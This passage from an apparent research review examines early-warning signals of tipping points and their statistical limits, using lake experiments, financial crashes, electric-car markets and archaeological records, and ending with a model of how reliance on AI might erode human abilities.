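The standard error of an estimated lag-1 autocorrelation ρ from n observations is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 50 observations per window, the first increase in the table, from 0.14 to 0.43, is about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. For the increase to be twice the standard error, an analyst would need about 86 observations in each of two separate windows, or 14 years of monthly data or 43 years of quarterly data in total. Short windows also bias the estimate downwards. With 20 observations, a true autocorrelation of 0.83 is estimated at about 0.66 on average.

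Observing more often improves the estimate of r only until the observations are much closer together than the recovery time, 1/r, which is the time a disturbance takes to fade. After that, precision depends on how many recovery times the record covers. A record of 50 recovery times gives r to within about 20%, and a record of ten to within about 45%. Because recovery slows near the threshold, a window of fixed length covers fewer recovery times there. A window 50 time units long covers 100 at a = 0, but fewer than ten at a = 0.38. The estimate therefore becomes less precise near the threshold, although the signal also gets bigger.

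### The bass in Peter Lake

The best-known success in the field is a whole-lake experiment that Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2011. Small fish were abundant in Peter Lake, in northern Michigan, and ate the tiny animals that graze on algae. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, to push the food web towards a state dominated by bass. They left neighbouring Paul Lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake's algae more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

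The comparison lake makes this much stronger evidence than a historical record. Both lakes had the same weather, so a run of unusual summers would have affected both. The researchers also controlled the driver and could sample far more often than an economist can.

The lead time is measured to the end of the shift, but a food web starts to change well before then, so a manager trying to prevent the shift would have had less time to act. A later lake experiment addressed this problem by acting on a warning. One lake with a known driver also can't show how often the same statistics would give false alarms in lakes where no shift was coming.

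### Slowing down without a jump

In 2013, Sonia Kéfi and colleagues showed that the same signals also precede harmless transitions, in which a system changes smoothly and reversibly. In the lake model from the first section, a recycling strength of 1.5 makes the lake's response steep but reversible. Yet as the load rises from zero to 0.20, the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.026 and the variance grows almost fortyfold. An analyst who had only the fluctuations would see a warning as strong as any before a fold, but the lake then passes through the steep part of its curve and recovers its resilience.

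Sanders and colleagues tried to solve a version of this problem in October 2026. Near the kind of bifurcation they studied, the deviation u from the stable state follows

du/dt = μu + cu³

where μ is negative as long as the state is stable, so that −μ is the recovery rate. If c is negative, a new state grows smoothly out of the old one once μ passes zero. If c is positive, the system jumps. Standard signals track only μ. The method of Sanders and colleagues estimates c as well, by taking the change between successive observations and fitting it to u and u³. The information about c comes mostly from large fluctuations. When c is positive, the system returns from a large deviation less strongly than its response to small ones would suggest.

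They tested this on simulated data, with 100 runs of each type for each setting. They scored the method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher estimate of c to a randomly chosen abrupt case than to a randomly chosen gradual one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With the longest records, 5,000 units of the model's time, the score approached 1 when μ was about −10, well before random jumps became very likely at about −3.5. Records of 10 to 50 units gave weaker results, and with shorter records the score stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range. With a single unit it could fall to 0.42, worse than guessing.

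These records are extremely long in practice. At μ = −10, the recovery time is a tenth of a unit, so 5,000 units amount to 50,000 recovery times, or over 4,000 years for a system that takes a month to recover. Larger fluctuations would shorten the record needed, but they also make it more likely that a shock tips the system while the analyst is still collecting data. In a simulated system spread out in space, observing many places at once allowed the method to reach high scores with far shorter records, though jumps caused by noise also seemed to come earlier in some of these cases.

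The method doesn't yet apply to the folds in most of this theory. At a fold, the most important nonlinear term is quadratic rather than cubic, so the analyst would have to fit a different equation. The lake with a recycling strength of 1.5 has no bifurcation to classify.

A warning can also correctly detect a loss of resilience when no transition follows. If the parameter a rises to 0.38 in the cubic model and then stops, the system's recovery does slow, but the system won't shift unless a shock pushes it. Ashwin and colleagues list a driver that doesn't keep moving in one direction as one reason extrapolation fails. Such a warning counts as a false alarm in measures of reliability, though the people responsible for a lake would probably still want to know how close it had come to shifting.

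### When the shocks change

In the formula V = s²/(2r), the variance depends on the strength of the shocks, s, as well as the recovery rate, r. If the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples, even though the system is as resilient as before. If they shrink by about 70% while a rises from 0 to 0.38, the tenfold increase in variance disappears.

For this reason, analysts usually want autocorrelation to rise along with variance, since stronger shocks alone don't change autocorrelation. But shocks can also become more persistent, for example if bad harvests start to come in runs. Suppose a system has a true lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.43, the value in the table at a = 0.3. If the correlation between successive shocks rises from 0 to 0.6, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.82. This is almost the same as the value at a = 0.38, at the edge of the fold, but the recovery rate hasn't changed.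 The variance also increases by about 70%, so an analyst who checked both statistics would still miss the error.

An analyst can guard against this by measuring the shocks directly, or by following a similar system that receives the same shocks but isn't near a threshold. Paul Lake served as that comparison for Peter Lake, but societies rarely have one.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Most evidence for early-warning signals comes from records that ended in a known shift. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued in 2012 that studying only such records leads to a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, which is the mistake of concluding that someone who matches the evidence is probably guilty because an innocent person would rarely match it.

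Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes will tip next year, and a warning test detects 80% of the lakes that will tip but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Monitoring all 1,000 lakes would produce 114 alarms, of which 16 would be correct and 98 false. Only 14% of the alarms would be correct, and this share falls as shifts become rarer. A study of only the 20 lakes that tipped would make the test look reliable, because it would find warnings in 16 of them and could not count false alarms in the lakes that didn't tip.

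Boettiger and Hastings also identified a subtler bias. They simulated populations that were not approaching any bifurcation and selected those that had crashed by chance. Before the crash, these populations showed rising warning statistics more often than the rest. A population that happens to drift to the edge of its basin of attraction makes a long, slow excursion, which raises both variance and autocorrelation. The rise can thus look, in hindsight, like a warning of a crash that was random. Researchers who choose famous collapses and then look for signals before them probably overestimate how often the signals work, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how many uneventful records they would have had to examine.

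### Jumps without slowing down

Critical slowing down appears only if a slowly changing driver moves a stable equilibrium and the system's state stays close to that equilibrium. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, review cases where this signal fails. Slowing down may not precede shifts that follow a large shock or a fast change in the driver. Some systems speed up instead, and some transitions may have no warning.

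Early-warning signals can miss transitions caused by large shocks because a shock can tip a system whose recovery rate is still healthy. In the cubic model at a = 0, an upward shock larger than 1 tips the system, but the lag-1 autocorrelation the day before is 0.14, as low as at any earlier point on the way up. Slower recovery can indicate that a smaller shock would now be enough, but not when a shock will arrive.

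When the driver moves fast, a warning may or may not appear. In the rate-induced example from the first section, the system tips when the driver moves faster than a critical speed. If μ is 1 in that example, the recovery rate is 2 when the driver is still, 1.41 at half the critical speed and 0.63 at 90% of it. If the speed rises slowly, the falling recovery rate gives a warning. If the speed jumps from half the critical speed to just above it, the last reading before the system starts to tip is 1.41, which is too high to serve as a warning.

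A slow process elsewhere in the system can also hide the one that is about to fail. Suppose a second process always recovers at a rate of 0.5, and the measured variable reflects both. The slowest recovery rate in the system then stays at 0.5 until the cubic part's rate drops below that, which happens only at a = 0.354, when the driver has covered 92% of the distance from 0 to the fold.

Ashwin and colleagues describe how, when one system drives another, the second may tip with little warning. Suppose a slow driver takes 30 years to push an industry to its threshold, the industry then collapses over two years, and the housing market of its home town reacts within weeks. There may be good warning of the industry's collapse during the 30 years. But the housing market is far from its own threshold until the industry starts to collapse, so any warning about housing has to come within those two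 years. In some of their simulations of this kind, the first system's tipping point was predictable but the second's wasn't.

### Flickering and snapshots

With strong noise, a bistable system may flicker, or jump back and forth between its two states, long before the fold. Flickering also raises the variance, but through the jumps themselves. If the cubic model spends 90% of its time near x = −1 and 10% near x = 1, the jumps alone contribute a variance of 0.36. With shocks of strength s = 0.3, small fluctuations around the lower state at a = 0 would contribute only 0.02.

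Flickering is more informative than slowing down in one respect, because repeated visits to two distinct values suggest that the second state already exists. A histogram of the observations then has two peaks. But a driver that alternates between high and low values, like a policy that successive governments adopt and repeal, would also produce two peaks in a system with one stable state. Flickering also requires shocks strong enough to bring the system back, and if jumps back are rare, the first visit to the other state may last for decades.

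Where long records don't exist, researchers can compare many places at a single moment. Neighbouring places, or members of a network, should differ more as the system loses resilience. In practice these spatial signals have been unreliable, because places also differ for permanent reasons. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated networks whose members support each other, and weakened the links until the first member tipped. The variance across the network fell as the tipping point approached, because well-connected members lost more of their extra support and became more like the rest.

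To fix this, they compared each member with its own earlier level. Suppose three towns start at 10, 20 and 30 and later stand at 9, 17 and 25. The variance between the towns has fallen from 100 to 64, but their changes are −1, −3 and −5, so the variance of the changes has risen from 0 to 4. Bandara and colleagues tested this measure on 40 networks under ten conditions, using models of epidemics, cooperating species, gene regulation and coupled two-state systems. To pass, the variance of the changes had to rise, and rise faster towards the end, because a steady increase doesn't indicate that a threshold is close. It passed in at least 85% of the networks in eight of the ten conditions, and in 60% in the worst condition. The measure also kept most of its performance when up to 80% of the members were missing from the data.

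This measure seems more practical for social data than one that needs thousands of recovery times, since many statistics cover hundreds of regions or firms. But its success rates come from simulations that were all approaching a tipping point, so they don't include false alarms. The measure also needs a baseline from well before the threshold. If monitoring starts late, the baseline may already include part of the decline.

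### Learned detectors

Researchers can use machine learning instead of choosing a statistic by hand. A detector can learn from many examples which combinations of features precede a shift, but its performance depends heavily on where those examples come from.

Since real transitions are rare, many researchers have trained their detectors on simulated ones. The University of Waterloo's *Artificial intelligence may be set to reveal climate-change tipping points* reports that a well-known classifier of this kind, from 2021, predicted tipping points more accurately than existing approaches and also gave information about the state that would follow. Such information would help with the problem of harmless transitions. But as Falmagne and colleagues point out, an algorithm trained on simulations can only discover warning features that the simulated models contain.

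Results on more realistic data have been uneven. In *Early Warning of Ocean Tipping Points*, Prime and Sinha (2026) applied deep learning to ocean data and found that it worked much better in the Labrador Sea than in the nearby Irminger Sea. They concluded that current models are "not yet capable of robust tipping point detection", but saw promise in models built specifically for ocean data. Forecasting the date of a shift is harder still. The American Physical Society notes that early-warning signals can rarely do this, and describes a method by Zijia Liu of Tongji University and colleagues that aims to do so from fairly short periods of observation.

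Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI*, a news item of October 2026, announced "key steps" towards deep-learning models that predict irreversible shifts in climate and other systems. A method from Caltech and two partner institutions can make such forecasts without any examples of tipping. In *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network only on a system's behaviour before its tipping point. The network forecasts the system's future by using each forecast as the input for the next. A separate check measures how much the forecasts violate a known physical law, such as the conservation of mass. The network had no training data from beyond the tipping point, so its forecasts of that period tend to break the law. The method predicts a tipping point at the first future date when the violation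 exceeds a set limit.

They set the limit by measuring how large the violations usually are in ordinary conditions. This lets them guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms, but guaranteeing a low maximum requires a lot of data. By their formula, the lowest maximum that can be guaranteed with 95% confidence is about 14% with 100 calibration samples and about 4% with 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover missed transitions.

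The method predicted the abrupt break-up of cloud cover at high carbon dioxide levels in a simplified model. It did so 2.45 years ahead, with an error of about ten days, using only conservation of mass. It also predicted when a simulated wing would lose lift, and a network trained on one type of air flow still worked on a more turbulent one. Standard early-warning signals weren't reliable in these systems. All the tests used simulations, and real-world observations would be much less clean.

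The larger obstacle to using the method on a society is that it needs a law that holds on both sides of the threshold and that a wrong forecast would violate. No law like the conservation of mass applies to an electorate or a profession. Economies do have accounting identities, such as total spending being equal to total income, but a forecast could satisfy these and still get the important outcomes wrong.

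### Thousands of small collapses

Falmagne and colleagues studied r/place, a social system with enough real transitions to learn from. In this 2022 event, run by the discussion site Reddit, 10.4 million people edited a shared picture over three and a half days. Each could recolour one pixel every five minutes. Communities organised to draw and defend about 10,900 images, and sometimes replaced each other's. Falmagne and colleagues counted a transition when more than 35% of an image's pixels differed from its usual appearance over the previous three hours and this share was at least six times its recent average.

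They trained decision trees on 1.53 million moments from these images. The inputs covered the last seven hours of 19 quantities, including variance, autocorrelation and the share of attacked pixels that defenders had restored, plus a few fixed features of each image. When they set the alarm to detect half of the transitions less than 20 minutes away, the false-positive rate was 3.7%. This was significantly better than using the level or Kendall's tau of any standard signal alone. A detector trained on the 2022 event also worked on the 2023 event, which is a stronger test than holding back part of the same data.

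Even a rate of 3.7% produces many false alarms when transitions are rare. If one moment in 100 were within 20 minutes of a transition, there would be about seven false alarms for each correct alarm.

Early versions of the detector relied on a false warning sign created by the definition of a transition. A change counted as a transition only if it was six times larger than recent changes, so images with a quiet recent past were more likely to qualify, and the algorithm used that quietness to predict them. The researchers corrected this by keeping only moments with a quiet recent past, which removed a quarter of the data. Researchers who define a social collapse by how abrupt it is compared with the years before it could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

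The trained detector also didn't confirm a single general signal. Before a transition, some images recovered from attacks more slowly, while others recovered faster. Little innovation, poor coordination, a turbulent history and a simple design also pointed to a coming transition. Some transitions were temporary and the old image came back, so the detector was predicting abrupt change in general, not specifically shifts between alternative stable states.

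r/place shows that warnings are possible in a social system when there are thousands of comparable cases, complete records every five minutes and a clear definition of the event. A national economy or a political system offers a handful of past transitions at best, each under different institutions, and a detector trained on so few would mostly learn the peculiarities of those cases.

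## Have early-warning signals preceded economic or social shifts?

Researchers have looked for early-warning signals in car adverts, share prices, ancient villages and tweets about measles, and have often reported finding them. But nearly all of these researchers already knew the outcome when they ran the test. One exception is the British market for used electric cars, where the outcome was still open. In several cases, growth alone could have produced the same statistics.

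### Electric cars on Auto Trader

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, treated the dominance of petrol and diesel cars as a stable state and asked whether it was losing resilience. They used records from Auto Trader, the UK's largest website for buying and selling cars, to calculate the share of each day's advert views that went to battery-electric cars from 2018 to July 2023. Most of the adverts were for used cars. They called the early-warning signals "opportunity" signals because they thought a shift to electric cars was desirable.

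Interest in electric cars spiked five times. The first two followed government announcements in February and November 2020 of a ban on selling new petrol cars. The third came with the fuel shortages of September 2021, and the last two with jumps in fuel prices in March and June 2022. After each spike, the researchers counted the days until the share of views had fallen three quarters of the way back to its earlier level. The return took over six times as long in June 2022 as in November 2020. Autocorrelation and variance, measured in two-year rolling windows, also rose (Kendall's tau of 0.76 and 0.89, respectively).

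The slower return is suggestive, but the shocks differed in kind. An announcement is news for a few days, while expensive petrol can keep people looking at electric cars for weeks. Boulton and colleagues argued they had controlled for such differences by measuring each return relative to its own spike. This method corrects for the size of a reaction, but not for how long its cause lasts.

The journal published its exchange with the referees, who raised several of the main objections. One of them, Lennart Baumgärtner, asked what a tipping point means for a technology that spreads along an S-curve. Boulton and colleagues replied that it is the critical mass at which one more adopter sets off adoption by most of the rest. If such a threshold exists, interest would have stalled below it had prices and policies stopped improving. They kept improving, so the data can't show whether interest would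 have stalled.

Growth in a new product's share can raise the variance even when there is no threshold. Electric cars received 0.9% of enquiries on Auto Trader in 2019 and 7% in 2023. If daily swings are always about a tenth of the current share, their standard deviation rises from 0.09 to 0.7 percentage points, and the variance increases sixtyfold. Analysing the logarithm of the share would remove this effect, but the researchers analysed the share itself.

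The spikes might explain the rise in autocorrelation, though growth in the share alone doesn't. Baumgärtner pointed out that one spike affects every window that contains it. The earliest two-year windows contain none of the five spikes, and the latest contain three. The researchers answered that both indicators still rose when they used a smoothing curve that removed the spikes better. But they tested significance by shuffling the observations, which can make an ordinary record look exceptional. The 1,286 windows also overlap heavily, because the whole record is less than three windows long.

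The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars on this evidence. He noted that a market might have a range of equilibria, from no electric cars to only electric cars, and could move along it gradually as prices change. The researchers agreed that they had not firmly established a tipping point and softened their wording.

The researchers also divided the adverts by price. For cars between £10,000 and £20,000, the share of views began rising sharply in December 2022, after a rise in autocorrelation. But most of the trends within price bands were not statistically significant. The researchers thought the upturn plausibly came from a fall in prices, as more cars from three-year leases reached the used market from March 2023. Cheaper cars would attract more views whether or not the market had a threshold.

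A fairly simple check would be to apply the same statistics to something else that was gaining views on the site but isn't expected to have a tipping point, such as a newly popular brand or body type. If autocorrelation rose there too, the signals for electric cars would be weak evidence of a tipping point.

### Petrol cars in three markets

In *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined petrol and diesel cars' share of new-car sales in China, the United States and the three largest European markets combined. That share began to fall abruptly in Europe and China at the start of 2020, but not in the United States. The researchers calculated the early-warning indicators using only data from before 2020, which also excluded the pandemic.

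Autocorrelation and variance both rose strongly in Europe and China. In the US, where there was no abrupt fall, the indicators gave no consistent signal. The theory predicts this pattern, but if the signals were unrelated to the declines, two signals among three markets would still match the two that declined a third of the time. The rolling window covered half of each record, so each market provides only two non-overlapping windows.

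The growth problem also remains. When almost all other cars are petrol or diesel, swings in the share of electric cars appear as opposite swings in the petrol and diesel share. These swings grow as electric sales grow. Policy could add to them, for example if buyers rush to beat the end of a subsidy and sales then slump. Mercure and colleagues acknowledge that interventions may influence the indicators.

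They supported their conclusion with simulations in which electric cars come to dominate in Europe and China by 2050 under existing policies, but not in the US or India. The simulations aren't fully independent evidence, because the model assumes that people are more likely to choose a technology the larger its market share. This feedback can create a tipping point, so the model can show when one might occur but not whether the assumption is right.

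Accelerating growth also doesn't show whether a market is approaching a tipping point. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* reports that early adoption worldwide has been exponential, and suggests that tipping points may be part of the reason. If the growth is self-propelling, the market has already left its old state and it is too late for an early warning. But falling battery prices and new policies could also drive this growth without any threshold being crossed.

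The University of Exeter's press release, *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, described an "irreversible shift". The study itself is more cautious and places the tipping point in the recent past or the next few years. Neither includes a case in which prices or policies moved back but sales did not, which would be evidence of irreversibility.

### Crashes without slowing down

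Stock markets offer far longer records, and crashes look like good candidates for critical transitions. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) analysed the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash, they used about four years of daily prices, ending at the year's highest price, at least a month before the crash, so that the fall could not create the signal. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. Results were broadly similar for the crashes examined in two other US indices, one German index and one British index.

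If a system recovers as fast as before, stronger shocks raise its variance but leave its autocorrelation flat (see the previous section). Guttal and colleagues concluded that crashes are probably "stochastic transitions", a form of noise-induced tipping in which growing fluctuations push the market out of its current state while it is far from any fold.

In the cubic model, stronger shocks can greatly shorten the average wait before the system jumps to the other state. At a = 0 with shocks of strength 0.2, the standard approximation for escape times gives an average wait of over a million time units. At a strength of 0.4, it gives about a hundred. The variance only quadruples and the lag-1 autocorrelation stays at 0.14, so rising variance can be a warning even when the system isn't slowing down.

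Guttal and colleagues also searched the Dow's whole 115-year record for alarms, a rare step in this field. They defined an alarm as a Kendall's tau above 0.9 for variance and a related measure, and found 16 episodes. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false alarms.

That count is generous. Its successes include an alarm that ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of 1929, and a 1983 alarm on the American index that was credited with anticipating a crisis in Israel. If both are false alarms, nine of the 16 were wrong. The finding that no crash was missed also depends on which falls count as crashes. In the first half of 1962, for example, US shares fell by more than a fifth, and the nearest alarm had ended the year before.

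The alarm still seems to be somewhat informative. By the researchers' dates, it was on for about 22 of the 115 years, and all four major crashes came while it was on or within two weeks after it ended. An alarm that was on at random for a fifth of the time would match this less than once in 500 tries. But the researchers chose its settings knowing when the crashes had happened, so the result is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. Investors would also have found the alarm hard to use, because its lead time ranged from under two months to over four years.

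*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) tested six time series from four crises. The table gives Kendall's tau for the trends in the paper's shorter samples, which cover the 200 trading days before each crisis. The TED spread is the gap between the interest rates that banks and the US government pay on three-month loans, and the VIX measures how volatile traders expect US shares to be.

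| Crisis and series | Trend in autocorrelation | Trend in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2008, TED spread | 0.49 | −0.86 |
| 2008, VIX | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Critical slowing down should make both numbers positive, but they are both positive only in 1987. If every trend were equally likely to go up or down, one or two of the six series would have two positive numbers by chance. Diks and colleagues reported statistical evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash, but mixed or insignificant results for the later crises.

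The two studies disagree about the same index. Guttal and colleagues found no slowing down in the S&P 500 before 1987. They found rising variance before 2008, but the table shows a strong fall. Different settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Guttal and colleagues used 500-day windows, while these results come from 100-day windows. The studies also ended their 2008 records at different dates, one at the spring peak and the other in mid-September. If a different window or a few months of data can reverse the sign of a trend, nobody should rely on that trend unless the settings were chosen in advance.

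*Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues, 2014) reported slowing down and flickering in stock markets around the bubble associated with the 2008 crisis, but its evidence comes from that single, well-defined bubble. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examined seven liquidation cascades in cryptocurrency derivatives, in which forced sales push prices down and trigger more forced sales. The warning signals differed from one cascade to the next, even though this feedback is about as clear as any in economics.

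Share prices might not slow down even if the financial system had a threshold, because traders could profit from a slow, predictable recovery after a dip by buying early, and their buying would speed up the recovery. Housing is much harder to trade quickly, and Diks and colleagues cite a study by Tan and Cheong that observed slowing down in the US housing market before the subprime crisis. Guttal and colleagues questioned whether housing results of this kind would hold under different settings.

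A crash also need not lead to a second stable state. The Dow regained its 1987 peak within two years, and conditions did not have to move far back first. The results on crashes are therefore weak evidence about slower economic changes, such as the loss of a profession's skills, where a quick recovery is less likely.

### Tree rings and radiocarbon dates

Archaeology provides records of societies that transformed themselves, sometimes repeatedly. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, studied farming communities in what is now the southwestern United States between about 500 and 1300. Their villages went through several periods, each with its own architecture and pottery, and building declined sharply between periods. Tree rings in the beams of their houses often show the exact year the tree was felled.

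The researchers used the number of trees felled each year as an indirect measure of social stability. They reasoned that unrest or doubt about the future would disrupt building. They expected these disruptions to last longer as a society lost resilience. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. In 1,000 random series with the same frequency structure as the record, trends this strong were rare (P = 0.0038). Variance also rose.

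Drought alone does not seem to explain the pattern. The researchers reconstructed how much of the region could grow maize each year and found several severe dips that were not followed by a collapse. The last transformation, in the late 1200s, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, was an exception to the pattern. The signals before it were erratic and the climate had turned sharply worse, so a shock may have played a larger part. Someone monitoring these statistics would probably have missed this collapse, even though it was the most complete of the five.

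Growth in building activity can by itself raise both the variance and the autocorrelation of beam counts, which weakens this evidence because the researchers scanned for signals while building was growing. Suppose tree felling fluctuates by 30% around its average, with a true autocorrelation of 0.6, and archaeologists recover a random sample of the beams. When an average year yields only five dated trees, chance differences in which beams survive hide most of the real pattern, and the measured autocorrelation is about 0.19. When an average year yields 50, it is about 0.49. The variance also rises, from about 7 to 275, even though resilience hasn't changed.

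The random series wouldn't reproduce this effect, because they have no built-in growth in the number of trees. A better test would be to discard beams at random from the later years until every year had a similar average, then recalculate. The researchers also used the decline in the same building record to date the start of each collapse, though these dates closely match the ends of periods that archaeologists had already identified from other remains.

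*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* compares two transformations in the same region, one at Mesa Verde, where social breakdown and violence accompanied the change, and one at Zuni, where people reorganised their communities peacefully. Variation in settlement size increased markedly before both transformations and was substantially greater at Mesa Verde. The level of variation might therefore distinguish dangerous transformations from harmless ones, but one example of each is not enough to set a reliable threshold.

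The record for Neolithic Europe is longer but much less precise. In most regions, population boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few centuries, according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*. Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan reported in 2016 that autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. They estimated population over time by summing the probability distributions of radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains.

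A radiocarbon date usually covers a range of decades or centuries, so one charred seed contributes to many neighbouring points in the time series. This creates autocorrelation unrelated to how a society recovers. The width of the range also changes over time, because the curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years is steep in some periods and nearly flat in others. If a flat stretch comes shortly before a collapse, it could look like slowing down.

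Downey and colleagues knew about this problem and used simulations to argue that calibration and uneven sampling were unlikely to explain the pattern. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* also found independent support for the population curves, which agree with the age structure of people buried in cemeteries. But the early-warning test depends on how quickly a population recovered from a bad decade, and a curve can follow the population's rise and fall over centuries and still be too blurred to show that.

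A boom followed by a bust also doesn't require two stable states. A population that outgrows its soil can overshoot a single equilibrium and then fall below it. Such a decline might be as deadly as a critical transition, but the population could recover without hysteresis if the soil became more fertile or there were fewer people to feed.

### Measles on Twitter

The closest case to a modern shift in opinion concerns vaccines. In December 2014, a measles outbreak began among visitors to the Disneyland parks in California. Demetri Pananos, Chris Bauch and colleagues reported in 2017 that tweets and Google searches about measles, from California and the United States as a whole, had shown signs of critical slowing down for a few years beforehand. The signs reversed after the outbreak.

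Their explanation involves a feedback between disease and opinion. When measles is rare, the vaccine can seem riskier than the disease, and people who refuse it may influence others. If enough people refuse, a population can tip into widespread refusal. An outbreak reminds people of the danger and makes vaccination attractive again, which moves the population away from the threshold. In their mathematical model, as in the data, resilience falls before an outbreak and recovers after it.

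Steady growth in the use of Twitter might explain a one-way trend, but it would not explain this reversal. However, an outbreak attracts sudden attention from journalists and public health agencies, which could change the statistics of tweets and searches even if opinion had not been near a threshold. The people who write about measles online also aren't a random sample of the parents who decide about vaccines.

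The more basic difficulty is that widespread refusal, the shift that the signals are supposed to precede, never happened. The outbreak was a shock to opinion and doesn't count as that shift. Pananos and colleagues pointed out that slowing down begins long before a system reaches its tipping point, so a signal without a transition doesn't contradict their theory. That is correct, but it also means the episode could hardly have disproved it. A stronger test would compare many counties or school districts and check whether vaccination later fell further in those where opinion had slowed down the most.

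### What hindsight adds

The studies differ in how far they protected themselves against hindsight.

| Case | Did the researchers know the outcome? | Did they examine records without a shift? | Did they issue a warning in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK used electric cars | No | No | Yes, but without a date |
| New cars in Europe and China | Yes, for the fall from 2020 | One, the US market | Not for that fall |
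| Crashes of the Dow | Yes | Yes, 115 years of prices | A conditional one, in 2015 |
| Four crises, 1987 to 2008 | Yes | Only simulated ones | No |
| Pueblo villages | Yes | Zuni, in a separate study | Not possible |
| Neolithic Europe | Yes | Only simulated ones | Not possible |
| Vaccine opinion | Yes, for the outbreak | No | No |

Studying only records known to end in a shift hides false alarms. A warning preceded each of the four famous crashes in the Dow, but between seven and nine of the 16 alarms in the full record were false. None of the other studies examined enough uneventful records to produce a comparable figure, so their signals could be either more reliable or less reliable than this.

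Hindsight also affects which data researchers examine and where they end the record. Diks and colleagues used the NASDAQ for the crash of 2000 because technology companies were at its centre, and Guttal and colleagues found a much stronger signal there than in the broader indices. An observer in 1999 would have had to watch dozens of indices without knowing which one mattered, and would probably have seen false alarms in some of them. The car-sales study ended its record at the start of 2020 because the decline began then, but an observer in 2017 would have had a shorter record and no reason to end it at any particular month.

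The two warnings that researchers gave in advance are hard to evaluate. In September 2015, Guttal and colleagues saw strongly rising variability in the NASDAQ and the German index, but not in the Dow. They wrote that a crisis might be approaching if the rise continued for some months. No crash comparable to 2008 occurred in the next two years, but they had given neither a date nor a precise condition, so it isn't clear that the warning failed. The forecast for used electric cars was similarly imprecise, and outsiders can't easily check what happened after July 2023 because Auto Trader owns the data and has not made them public.

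In a fair test, researchers would choose the series, the settings, the alarm level and the time limit before the outcome is known, and publish every alarm. This would be too slow for a single stock index. The Dow study lists eight crises in 115 years, and at that rate five more would take about 70 years. Hundreds of product markets or thousands of school districts could provide enough cases within a decade, if researchers could agree beforehand on what counts as a shift.

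## Could early-warning signals be detected in an economy changed by AI?

Researchers probably couldn't detect early-warning signals in the economy as a whole. The usual statistics require years of steady data, and AI is improving too fast for most variables worth tracking to settle between changes. Researchers have a better chance with particular skills in particular jobs, where they can take AI away for a while, or wait for it to fail, and measure how quickly people recover.

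### Which variable slows down

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, worked out how recovery would change as human ability approached a fold. Their model follows two abilities of an average adult, on a scale like that of an IQ test, with a standard deviation of 15. X is reasoning about unfamiliar problems and Y is accumulated knowledge. Without AI,

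dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

Each ability fades by itself and supports the other, and they settle at about X = 88 and Y = 105.

AI can strengthen or weaken any of these links. In the case that leads to a fold, it weakens the last one, because people who hand their reasoning to AI learn less from it. The 0.161 becomes

0.161 × (1 − 1.5H), where H = R⁴/(R⁴ + 1)

and R is AI capability divided by human ability. As people's ability falls, R rises, which weakens learning further. The driver, K, is the part of AI capability that doesn't depend on human ability. The table combines results from the paper with solutions of its equations. The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its size.

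| Driver K | Reasoning X | Knowledge Y | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 | 105 | 20 years |
| 0 | 77 | 83 | 18 years |
| 9.98 | 62 | 55 | 28 years |
| 11.975 | About 51 | About 33 | 431 years |
| Above 11.98 | No such state | No such state | None |

Recovery slows before the fold, but only late. When the recovery time has risen from 20 years to 28, average knowledge has already fallen by about 50 points, more than three standard deviations. Schools and employers would notice a drop that large without measuring autocorrelation.

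The slowing would be visible only in people's ability without AI, because in this model a disturbance to AI capability dies away almost at once, however close the fold is. The slowing would also be impossible to measure in practice. Even with continuous, error-free observation, distinguishing a recovery time of 28 years from one of 431 years at two standard errors would require two observation windows of about 270 years each.

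Jolakoski and colleagues don't yet present the slowing as something to monitor. Their model describes one average person and has no random fluctuations. They varied AI's effects freely because they know of no multi-year data for estimating them. The fold also occurs only when AI's effect is strong enough to have removed nearly two thirds of what reasoning adds to knowledge. With other model settings, AI raises both abilities.

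### A hundred observations

A variable that recovers in weeks would be much easier to monitor than one that recovers in decades. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a series' lag-1 autocorrelation has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, which means that recovery has become about three times slower. With n observations in each of two separate windows, the standard error of the difference is

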